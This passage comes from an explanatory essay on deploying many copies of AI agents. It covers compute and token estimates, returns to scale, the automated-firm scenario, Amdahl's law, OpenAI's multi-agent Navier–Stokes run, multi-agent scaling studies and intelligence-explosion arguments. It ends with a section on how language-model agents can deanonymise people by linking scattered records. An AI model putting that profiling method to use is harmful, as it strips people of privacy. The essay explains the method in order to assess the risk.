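| GPT-5, October 2025 | 19 trillion | 80 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Google, 2026 | 11.5 trillion | 48 million | 1.4 to 14 million |
| World, 2026 | 48 trillion | 200 million | 6 to 60 million |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Epoch's 2025 estimate did not clearly separate input from output. Counting both input and output would multiply the lower two rows by nine. The totals are also rising so quickly that any figure is soon out of date. The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026) gives a forecast for China alone that works out at 274 trillion tokens a day, more than half of Exponential View's figure for the world.

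OpenAI's 2026 token count is not public, so its hardware is a better basis for an estimate. The October estimate assumed 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the total at 1.7 million for 2025, after a fourfold rise in each of two years. If everything else stays the same, the estimate rises from 7 million workers to about 11 million. A third fourfold rise would raise it to around 43 million by the end of 2026. But newer models may use more compute per token or need fewer tokens for the same task, and either would change the estimate.

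In an October 2026 forecast, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use the supply of chips to estimate how many agents could run at once. They calculate how many advanced chips can be made with projected 2025 to 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports the result as 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. Because an agent can run all 168 hours of the week, they could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

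These figures count hours worked, not what gets done in them. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A hundred million agents that fall a little short of that standard could still be very useful for sorting letters, but they would be much less useful for jobs in which a person has to redo whatever the agent gets wrong.

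### Train once, deploy many

The calculation so far covers only adding chips to run an existing model. A developer can also use chips to train a better model, which improves every copy. Epoch AI argues that doing both gives AI *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that twice the compute yields more than twice the output.

Let $T$ be the compute for training, $I$ the compute for inference, and $f(T, I)$ the output, such as the number of letters sorted to a given standard. The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work:

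$$f(T, I) = g(T)\cdot I$$

The second is that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Training a small model for longer, or training it on the answers of a larger one, costs more at the start and makes every later answer cheaper. Letting a model reason at length, or try a problem several times and keep the best attempt, does the reverse. If dividing the training compute by $x$ requires $x^c$ times as much inference for the same output, then

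$$f(T, I) = f\left(\frac{T}{x},\ I\cdot x^{c}\right)$$

Setting $x = T$ and applying the first assumption gives

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\ I\cdot T^{c}) = g(1)\cdot I\cdot T^{c}$$

So output is proportional to $I \times T^c$, and doubling both kinds of compute multiplies it by $2 \times 2^c = 2^{1+c}$. Epoch's earlier work suggests that $c$ is about 1, though this is very uncertain. At that value, output quadruples. If $c$ were 0.5, output would multiply by about 2.8. If better training did nothing for efficiency, $c$ would be 0 and output would only double.

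Suppose a developer uses $10^{26}$ FLOP for training and the same for inference, and its copies sort a million letters. If it doubles the inference compute, they sort two million. If it doubles the training compute instead, and $c = 1$, the new model needs half as much compute per letter, so its copies can sort two million with the original inference compute. If it doubles both, the copies sort four million letters with twice the total compute.

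A developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs, while an employer has to train each clerk. Anthropic's accounts give a sense of how large that shared cost can be compared with the cost of running the model. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, more than twice the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

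Each assumption has limits. The first suits separate letters, which copies can sort independently. It fits a single hard problem poorly. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that returns to extra agents on such problems fall very quickly. The first assumption also depends on there being more letters to sort.

The trade-off in the second assumption usually holds over only a few factors of ten. Epoch shows that this limit is less of a problem than it seems, because a developer who doubles training and inference compute together keeps the ratio between them constant, and the trade-off only has to hold near that ratio. Eventually it must fail even there. A model needs at least about one operation to write an original token, and long before it reaches that limit, more training stops improving how well it sorts letters or reducing the compute it needs to sort them.

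The third difficulty is that prices may fall. Four times as many sorted letters are worth four times as much only if customers will pay the same for each, which seems unlikely in a market where everyone's output is quadrupling. Epoch sets this issue aside at the start.

Epoch also asks what would happen if the output were chips. Let $K$ be the stock of chips and $q$ the share of them that does training. If AI systems make all new chips, chips never wear out and all output goes into making more, then

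$$\frac{dK}{dt} \propto (1-q)\,K\,T^{c} \qquad\qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK$$

Each time $T$ doubles, the growth rate of $K$ rises by a factor of $2^c$, so growth keeps accelerating, whereas ordinary exponential growth has a constant rate. AI hardware has not shown this acceleration so far. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is very fast but roughly steady. People still have to design the factories, pay for them and wait for them to be built.

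### Can copies pool what they learn?

Copies would have a further advantage if each could learn from the experience of all the others. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped invent modern neural networks, thinks this kind of sharing is a central difference between digital and biological minds. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* describes thousands of identical copies looking at thousands of different datasets and sharing what they learn by averaging their weight changes.

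Suppose $N$ copies start with the same weights $w$. Copy number $i$ studies its own batch of text and works out the small change $\Delta w_i$ that would have improved its predictions. The system then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta w_i$$

All the copies are identical again, and each now includes something learned from text it never processed. This works because a given weight plays the same role in every copy. No two brains match in this way, so people have to teach one another, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". He thinks teaching would also be slow between computers that relied on the quirks of their own hardware, as brains do. Being able to run exactly the same model on different machines takes more energy, but one benefit is that the copies can pool what they learn.

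The argument is right about training. Developers split the training data among many chips and combine the resulting changes to the model, which is a large part of why a model contains more information than any one person could read.

In the serving process that Epoch describes, the rack reads the weights and writes only to each user's cache, so deployed copies have no weight changes to average. Later training on collected conversations produces a new model, but it doesn't pass information between copies while they are working.

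Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. They test a model before release, and the tests would mean less if the model changed every hour. A model that learned from its work could also spread one user's false claim, or a private detail from someone's letter, to everyone. These problems may have solutions. For now, though, running a thousand copies of a complaints agent for a day does not give the model a thousand days of experience.

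### The fully automated firm

Pooled learning is important in Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, which presents a much bolder picture of what copying could do to a company. Patel developed this picture with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a firm in which AI systems do every job, including management, and assumes models that can do basically anything a person can. He is only 25% sure that the picture roughly describes how such firms will work.

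Instead of hiring engineers, the firm would train one excellent AI engineer and run a million copies, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. Because the cost of training is spread across all the copies, the firm could justify giving them far more expertise than any employee could acquire. Management would change even more. Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot follow what 200,000 employees are doing. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and conduct every negotiation according to one plan.

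In Patel's account, a central model would then learn from what all these copies had seen and send out smaller, specialised versions of itself. The firm would allocate compute according to the value of each decision, perhaps spending $100 billion a year on the chief executive's thinking alone. Human companies rarely manage to copy the culture that made them successful, but an automated firm could duplicate its best division any number of times, so good ways of working would spread by selection.

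The copying Patel describes extends what developers already do, but the merging does not. Patel expects merging to happen through summaries, direct exchange of internal signals or edits to the weights, and concludes that there would be almost no miscommunication. But summaries leave things out, and today's copies have limited context windows and no common memory. A firm that could copy its managers but not merge them would still have to coordinate 30,000 bosses with the same judgment but different information.

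Patel acknowledges two limits. First, profit and loss give a firm an outside test of whether its internal plans are good. A company that grew to cover the whole economy would lose that test, so he expects firms to get bigger but doubts that one would take over everything. The second limit is control, because shareholders would know as little about their company as they do now, while its AI managers would know everything about it.

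Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, start from a similar assumption but are much less willing to predict what follows. They list open questions for economists, beginning with who would profit. If every firm can rent the same highly capable model for almost nothing, the model gives none of them an advantage. Profit would go to whoever has the resources that remain scarce. It isn't clear what those are, but they might include computing hardware, data, or people who know how a particular firm works.

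The two accounts differ on trade secrets. Patel thinks that intellectual property will matter more once firms can copy labour, because private data and know-how will be all that protects one firm from another. Chatterji and colleagues ask how long it would take an AI system to uncover a competitor's secrets. If it wouldn't take very long, firms might lose that protection too. This could also change which work they do themselves, since the fear of giving away secrets is one reason firms avoid outsourcing.

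They also ask how copies would change the hierarchy inside the firm. In a standard economic model, workers deal with the problems they can solve and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, because an expert's time is too valuable for routine cases. Copies of an expert would remove the shortage of expert time. Earlier work by Talamàs and Enrique Ide finds that if the AI can carry out projects alone, total output rises more, but the most knowledgeable people gain the most. If it can only help others with their problems, output rises less and the gains go to people with less knowledge. Which kind a firm adopts depends partly on its own choice and partly on what the models can do unsupervised.

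New firms might have an advantage because they have no old procedures to dismantle, or large firms might have one because they can afford the compute and have closer ties to the developers. Chatterji and colleagues leave this open as well. But there is a shortage of compute in 2026, which would favour the firms that can pay for it.

### What rations the copies

Epoch's article on the compute crunch estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. The demand figure is less certain because it is based on total tokens, and nobody outside the companies knows what share comes from large models rather than small ones. Developers are acting as if they are short of compute. Anthropic has said that customer demand exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch notes that the company has cut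 users' quotas at peak hours.

The first constraint is the number of chips and how well each one runs agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The difference came mostly from newer Nvidia chips with more and faster memory, which long sessions need. According to a Russian report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the newest of these chips delivered about half of what Epoch's index predicts in a test with a real model. It adds that the next generation should bring a gain of about 2.2-fold per chip, down from eightfold between the last two generations Epoch compared.

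Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI hardware runs smaller companies' models, image generators and video recommendation systems. A leading developer with enough money can outbid these users for some of it, so for any one company the shortage is partly a matter of price.

Power is harder to buy, because a data centre needs a grid connection and the grid takes years to extend. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and wants to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. The article quotes Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, on a "huge shortage of the power and labor" that the industry needs. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered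 all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports. Better chips can run more agents on the same power. NVIDIA says its GB300 racks can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its previous generation, though that is a manufacturer's best case.

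Prices have still fallen so far. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or to roughly a thirteenth each year. Hardware explains only a little of this, because the computing power a dollar buys has risen by only about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). Most of the rest probably comes from smaller models that can now do what only large ones could do before. The measure is narrow, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains. It tracks the cost of answering one multiple-choice science question with a model that gets at least 81.25% of such questions right, and the cost of a week of agent work may not have fallen at the same rate.

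The shortage may not last. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the chips they forecast served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but on the recent trend the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, prices will fall or many of those chips will stand idle. In the meantime, Epoch expects the largest models to become more expensive and customers who don't pay the higher price to move to smaller ones. A software company would then pay for the best agents it could get, while a ministry with 100,000 letters to sort could probably run as many copies of a cheap model as it liked.

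## When do more copies stop helping?

Extra copies help as long as there is separate work for them to do. No letter in a ministry's pile of 100,000 has to wait for the answer to another, so ten thousand copies would sort them about ten times as fast as a thousand. But many steps in a proof, a computer program or a plan depend on earlier ones, so extra copies may have nothing useful to do until another copy finishes the previous step. They also have to keep track of what the other copies are doing.

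Most jobs include some work that more copies can speed up and some that they can't. In the water review, unlimited copies could have cut Consult's two hours of sorting to almost nothing, but the experts' 22 hours of checking would have remained.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. Let $f$ be the fraction of a job that several workers can share, measured by the time it would take one worker, and let $N$ be the number of workers. Then

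$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \frac{f}{N}}$$

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours. More workers can share 95 of those hours, but the remaining five consist of steps that have to happen one after another.

| Workers | Time for the job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.01 hours | just under 20 |

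The job takes at least five hours with any number of workers, so the speedup never exceeds $1/(1-f)$, which is 20 here. Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves 51 minutes, and adding another 9,000 workers saves five more minutes.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the same formula to science. If AI made 40% of the work of research 90 times faster, research overall would go only about 65% faster, because the other work, such as experiments and peer review, would take as long as before. He calls the analysis simplistic because the bottlenecks may change.

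The law underestimates the benefit of extra workers when the job can grow. A ministry that can sort letters in minutes, for example, may decide to ask the public more questions, which creates more work to share. The law can also overestimate the benefit, because it assumes that workers never need to talk, wait for each other or repeat each other's work. The formula implies that an extra worker can be useless but never harmful, which experiments with AI agents contradict.

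The law also leaves out having many copies attempt the same problem and keeping the best result. This improves the odds that at least one attempt succeeds, though it doesn't shorten the chain of steps. OpenAI relied heavily on this method in September 2026.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents proved that it can.

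On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents could send messages within their own group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a flow that breaks down.

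OpenAI also included some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a breakdown. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler result to start from. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

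The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof received these insights and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Euler result alone took about 50 of those hours, so the enlarged effort lasted at most about 38 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

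The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If the group of 10,000 produced all of them, each agent wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or about 36,000 words, so the agents did most of their work alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

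The two token rates in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* give very different answers for how much human work this represents. At 240,000 tokens a day, the rate based on the speed of human thought, it comes to

$$\frac{130\ \text{billion}}{240{,}000} \approx 540{,}000\ \text{workdays}$$

or nearly 2,500 years for one person working 220 days a year. The other rate, 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, is based on what GPT-5 used to complete software tasks of known length:

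$$\frac{130\ \text{billion}}{8\ \text{million}} \approx 16{,}000 \qquad \frac{130\ \text{billion}}{800{,}000} \approx 160{,}000\ \text{workdays}$$

That is about 74 to 740 years. The answers differ because the first rate treats a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 wrote 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same number of working hours, so each of its tokens represents less human work. The ratio depends on the task, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed. Nobody has measured the ratio for research mathematics or for the model OpenAI used here. Much of the text also presumably went into failed approaches, some of which a good mathematician might have dropped after an afternoon.

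The run is strong evidence that thousands of agents can solve a problem together, but much weaker evidence that the problem needed that many. OpenAI published no results by group size, so outsiders can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof at the same time, later, or never. The model also improved during the run, which makes it hard to attribute the proof to the number of agents alone.

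People also did much of the coordinating. They chose the problem, divided the agents among different versions of it, moved agents to a line of work when it looked promising, and had the groups' insights pooled. The method suited mathematics because one correct proof from any group was enough, and a computer could check it.

Some of the necessary first steps were taken by people in earlier years. Quanta Magazine reports that the result built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method could not yet keep the outside force on the fluid smooth, as the prize problem requires. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been trying to close that gap with AI models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work. OpenAI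 denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### The same budget, split among several agents

A controlled experiment can show what OpenAI's run could not, though so far only with much smaller teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They kept the instructions, tools and total reasoning budget the same, so the agents in a team had to split the budget that a single agent had to itself.

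They organised the teams in four ways. In an *independent* team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their answers together. In a *centralised* team, a lead agent hands out work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate as equals. A *hybrid* team has a lead agent, but its members also have some direct contact with each other. The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks, and how the best and worst kinds of team compared with it.

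| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The percentages in the last two columns are relative. On financial analysis, a centralised team succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for one agent. Overall, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, or practically nothing, but the effect varied very widely.

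Records of the runs help explain the extremes. To assess a merger, one agent can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent combines what they found. A single agent has to do these one after another and runs short of budget before it has studied any of them in depth. The Minecraft tasks are mostly short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. One team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, which left only the third agent with necessary work, because looking up a recipe takes a single step and every agent could already see the inventory.

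Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. These tasks leave less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. The pattern didn't always hold, since decentralised teams gained a little on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in each run, and they estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks the teams got wrong. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks and independent teams on 63%, about 1.2 times as many. Error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success after the researchers accounted for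 other features of the teams. Central checking does seem to catch mistakes, but the 17.2 figure is a poor guide to how much that matters.

These teams were also small and used few tokens. The main comparison used at most four agents and averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while each agent in the Navier–Stokes run wrote millions. A side test with two Google models went up to nine agents. The weaker model did best with seven agents and the stronger one with fewer. Kim and colleagues expect communication to become the bottleneck in larger groups, because the number of turns in their runs grew faster than the number of agents. They leave open whether large groups might find better ways to organise themselves.

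### Larger teams in 2026

Later studies increased the number of agents, and several found that adding more eventually made results worse. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had between one and eight copies of a model discuss a question in turn, each reading everything the others had written. With the larger models, accuracy typically rose and then fell as copies were added, while the smallest models never gained from discussion.

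A longer discussion also means more text to read, which might have explained the fall. Li and colleagues therefore added neutral filler to keep the total length the same for every team size. In abstract algebra, one model still scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so those scores are 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The pattern is plausible and appears in several subjects, but the exact position of the peak could easily be due to chance.

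Token use can show a similar turning point. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. Low token use per agent is weak evidence that a team built a better application, because an agent that contributes nothing also uses few tokens.

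Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways to use 100 agents: working separately, as one big team, or as ten teams of ten. Each agent had twelve hours, and a program scored every solution so the researchers could keep the best one. Teammates shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it had scored.

The gain from repeated attempts has a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ independent attempts is

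$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is 0 for a single attempt, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Every tenfold increase therefore adds less than the one before. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts

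$$\text{best of 100 agents: } 52.1 + 2.51 \times 11.8 \approx 81.7$$

$$\text{best of 10 teams: } 79.0 + 1.54 \times 8.5 \approx 92.1$$

That puts the teams 13% ahead, and in the actual runs they led by 17%. The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on ten of twelve tasks.

One team of 100 gets only a single attempt, so it is worth running only if it scores better on average than smaller teams. Teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both, and ten teams of ten beat them by 8 to 30%. The researchers think this is because members copy each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas in a small team, but in a large one it leaves 100 agents refining the same solution. However, each of the larger sizes had only one to five runs, and the forum in teams of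 64 and 100 listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have changed the team size at which scores peaked.

On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, teams did worse than separate agents when one agent managed all the work and the others could not talk to each other. The workers had to wait for the manager, and every finding had to pass through it. Centralised teams did well in the financial analysis, but on these tasks a program had already scored every solution, so the manager's checking added little. The scoring also explains why separate agents did better here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where nothing picked out the best answer.

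The most favourable result for very large teams comes from Microsoft. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave agents six hours to rebuild a large piece of software without seeing its code. There was no manager. Agents announced which part they were taking, posted short notes on what they had found and merged their own work into a common version. Across five programs the average share of hidden tests passed rose with the size of the team:

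| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Pandoc converts documents from one format to another, so its work divides into many fairly separate parts, and each working part passes more tests. That probably explains why 1,024 agents still beat 128 on Pandoc, while the performance of Wang and colleagues' teams was already declining at 100 agents. The agents in the largest team also developed specialised roles, such as testing and merging other agents' code.

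Even so, the gains are small relative to the extra computation. Every agent had the same six hours, so 128 agents could use up to 128 times as much computation as one, for a score about one and a half times as high. A further eightfold increase in agents added four percentage points on pandoc. The extra computation may be worthwhile when time is short. The team of 128 passed 30% of pandoc's tests within half an hour, while eight agents took 90 minutes and a single agent had not reached 30% after two hours.

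Coordination also depends on whether the copies help each other, as Bostrom expected of his copy clans. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one model. Each copy held information that others needed to finish their tasks, sending it carried no penalty, and the copies were told to maximise the team's total revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the less capable o3-mini and 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

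Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, the o3 team reached 95%, so the copies understood the task. When software made the requests and the copies only had to answer them, the team reached 15%. The main problem was that the copies did not share information. A small reward for sharing helped models with this problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better, but identical weights do not guarantee that copies will share information.

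### Can research be divided?

How many copies can usefully work on one problem matters most for research, especially AI research. If AI systems could do that research themselves, better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers would find still better algorithms, and progress might keep accelerating in a process called an *intelligence explosion*. Models of this process usually assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if each one helps less than the last.

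Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that it is implausible to assume, as Epoch's increasing-returns argument does, that twice as many copies do twice as much work (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams that write the same paper have produced no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

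Trammell calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. Simulators that let engineers test many designs at once are an example, and so is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If $R$ is the amount of research effort available and $P$ is the amount that current methods can use at one time, the effective effort is whichever is smaller:

$$E = \min(R, P)$$

If a laboratory has a million copies of an AI researcher but can usefully employ only 10,000 of them, it would gain nothing from adding another million but a lot from finding a way to employ 20,000.

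The time experiments take and the difficulty of coordinating researchers both keep $P$ down. Experiments take time partly because some of the calculations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make each one shorter. A laboratory could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if every weight could take only two values, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2 to the power of ten trillion versions, far too many to store or test. Coordination is difficult because a million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and records without years of training. He thinks this could raise $P$ a great deal, but not without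 limit.

What happens after automation then depends on how quickly $P$ grows. If $P$ grows at least as fast as the research effort, it never limits progress, and the usual prediction of an explosion stands. If $P$ grows more slowly than the research effort but faster than the technology the research is improving, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If $P$ grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

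Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them, and that automation will probably still cause an explosion. He adds that AI could also speed up research if each copy became a better researcher, or if copies became more varied in how they think. Today's copies share too many biases to provide that variety, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

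*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more optimistic about how much extra researchers could do. It argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, though it accepts that long training runs could limit the pace. As evidence, it points out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is likely true, but it is evidence about numbers near today's, and a field that would slow that much with fewer researchers might still have no use for a thousand times as many.

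Trammell proposes an experiment to find out when more copies stop helping. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a longer test would make it difficult to separate that effect from the effect of adding agents. The researchers would look for the point where extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

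Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of AI research agents with a formula based on the logarithms of their number and of the time they have. The fit is close, but the chosen formula has diminishing returns built in and doesn't allow for extra agents doing harm. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working separately did no better than one on a training problem much like the one Trammell suggests, although four agents gained 21% on a programming puzzle.

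*AutoScientists* (2026) had better results on the same kind of training problem. Its agents formed three teams, which worked on the model's design, its training schedule and the method for adjusting its weights. They found seven improvements. Each experiment took five minutes on one chip. Three teams can run three experiments in that time, but if each improvement had to build on the one before, finding all seven would take at least 35 minutes, however many agents there were.

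## What can be learned about people by joining many data sources?

Copies of an AI system can divide up the work of searching records about people. With enough copies and enough access, the system can find out things about millions of people that no single source contains. It can also be wrong about many of them. When the cases it is searching for are rare, even a very accurate system can flag a hundred innocent people for every person it is meant to find.

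### How harmless records become a profile

Suppose someone writes anonymously to a ministry to complain about a late payment. The letter mentions a recent knee operation, a bus route the council has cut and a daughter about to start secondary school. An AI system could try to identify the writer by first extracting these facts from the text. Older software could use such facts only if someone had already entered them in a database. The AI system would then search other collections, such as a neighbourhood forum or a school newsletter, for people who fit, and link the records that seem to belong to one person. The result might contain a name, an address and a medical history, even if no source had all three.

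A few facts can be enough because each one rules out most of the population. Picking one person out of 300 million takes about 28 bits of information:

$$\log_2 300{,}000{,}000 \approx 28.2$$

If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, a date of birth provides about 15 bits. Sex provides one more. The United States has roughly 30,000 postcodes with residents, so a postcode provides another 15. The total is 31 bits, slightly more than the task requires. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that these three facts single out 87% of Americans. It also cites a study of mobile phone data in which four points of place and time singled out 95% of people. The bits can be added only if the facts are independent. Someone who lives in Bergen probably speaks Norwegian, so knowing that they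 speak it adds very little.

Until recently, hardly anyone went to this trouble over an ordinary person. *Practical obscurity* is the protection people have when information about them exists but takes too much effort to gather. The phrase comes from the 1989 US Supreme Court decision *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. Most of what such a record contains is already public somewhere, in a courthouse or a police station, but the Court let the FBI refuse. It saw a great difference between entries scattered across the country, which someone could find only by a diligent search, and a single computer summary of them.

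The decision was about what the government has to release under the Freedom of Information Act. It didn't stop anyone from visiting the courthouses, so people's protection still depended on how much those visits would cost.

### A few dollars per person

Lermen and colleagues measured how cheaply language models can identify people who write online under made-up usernames. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

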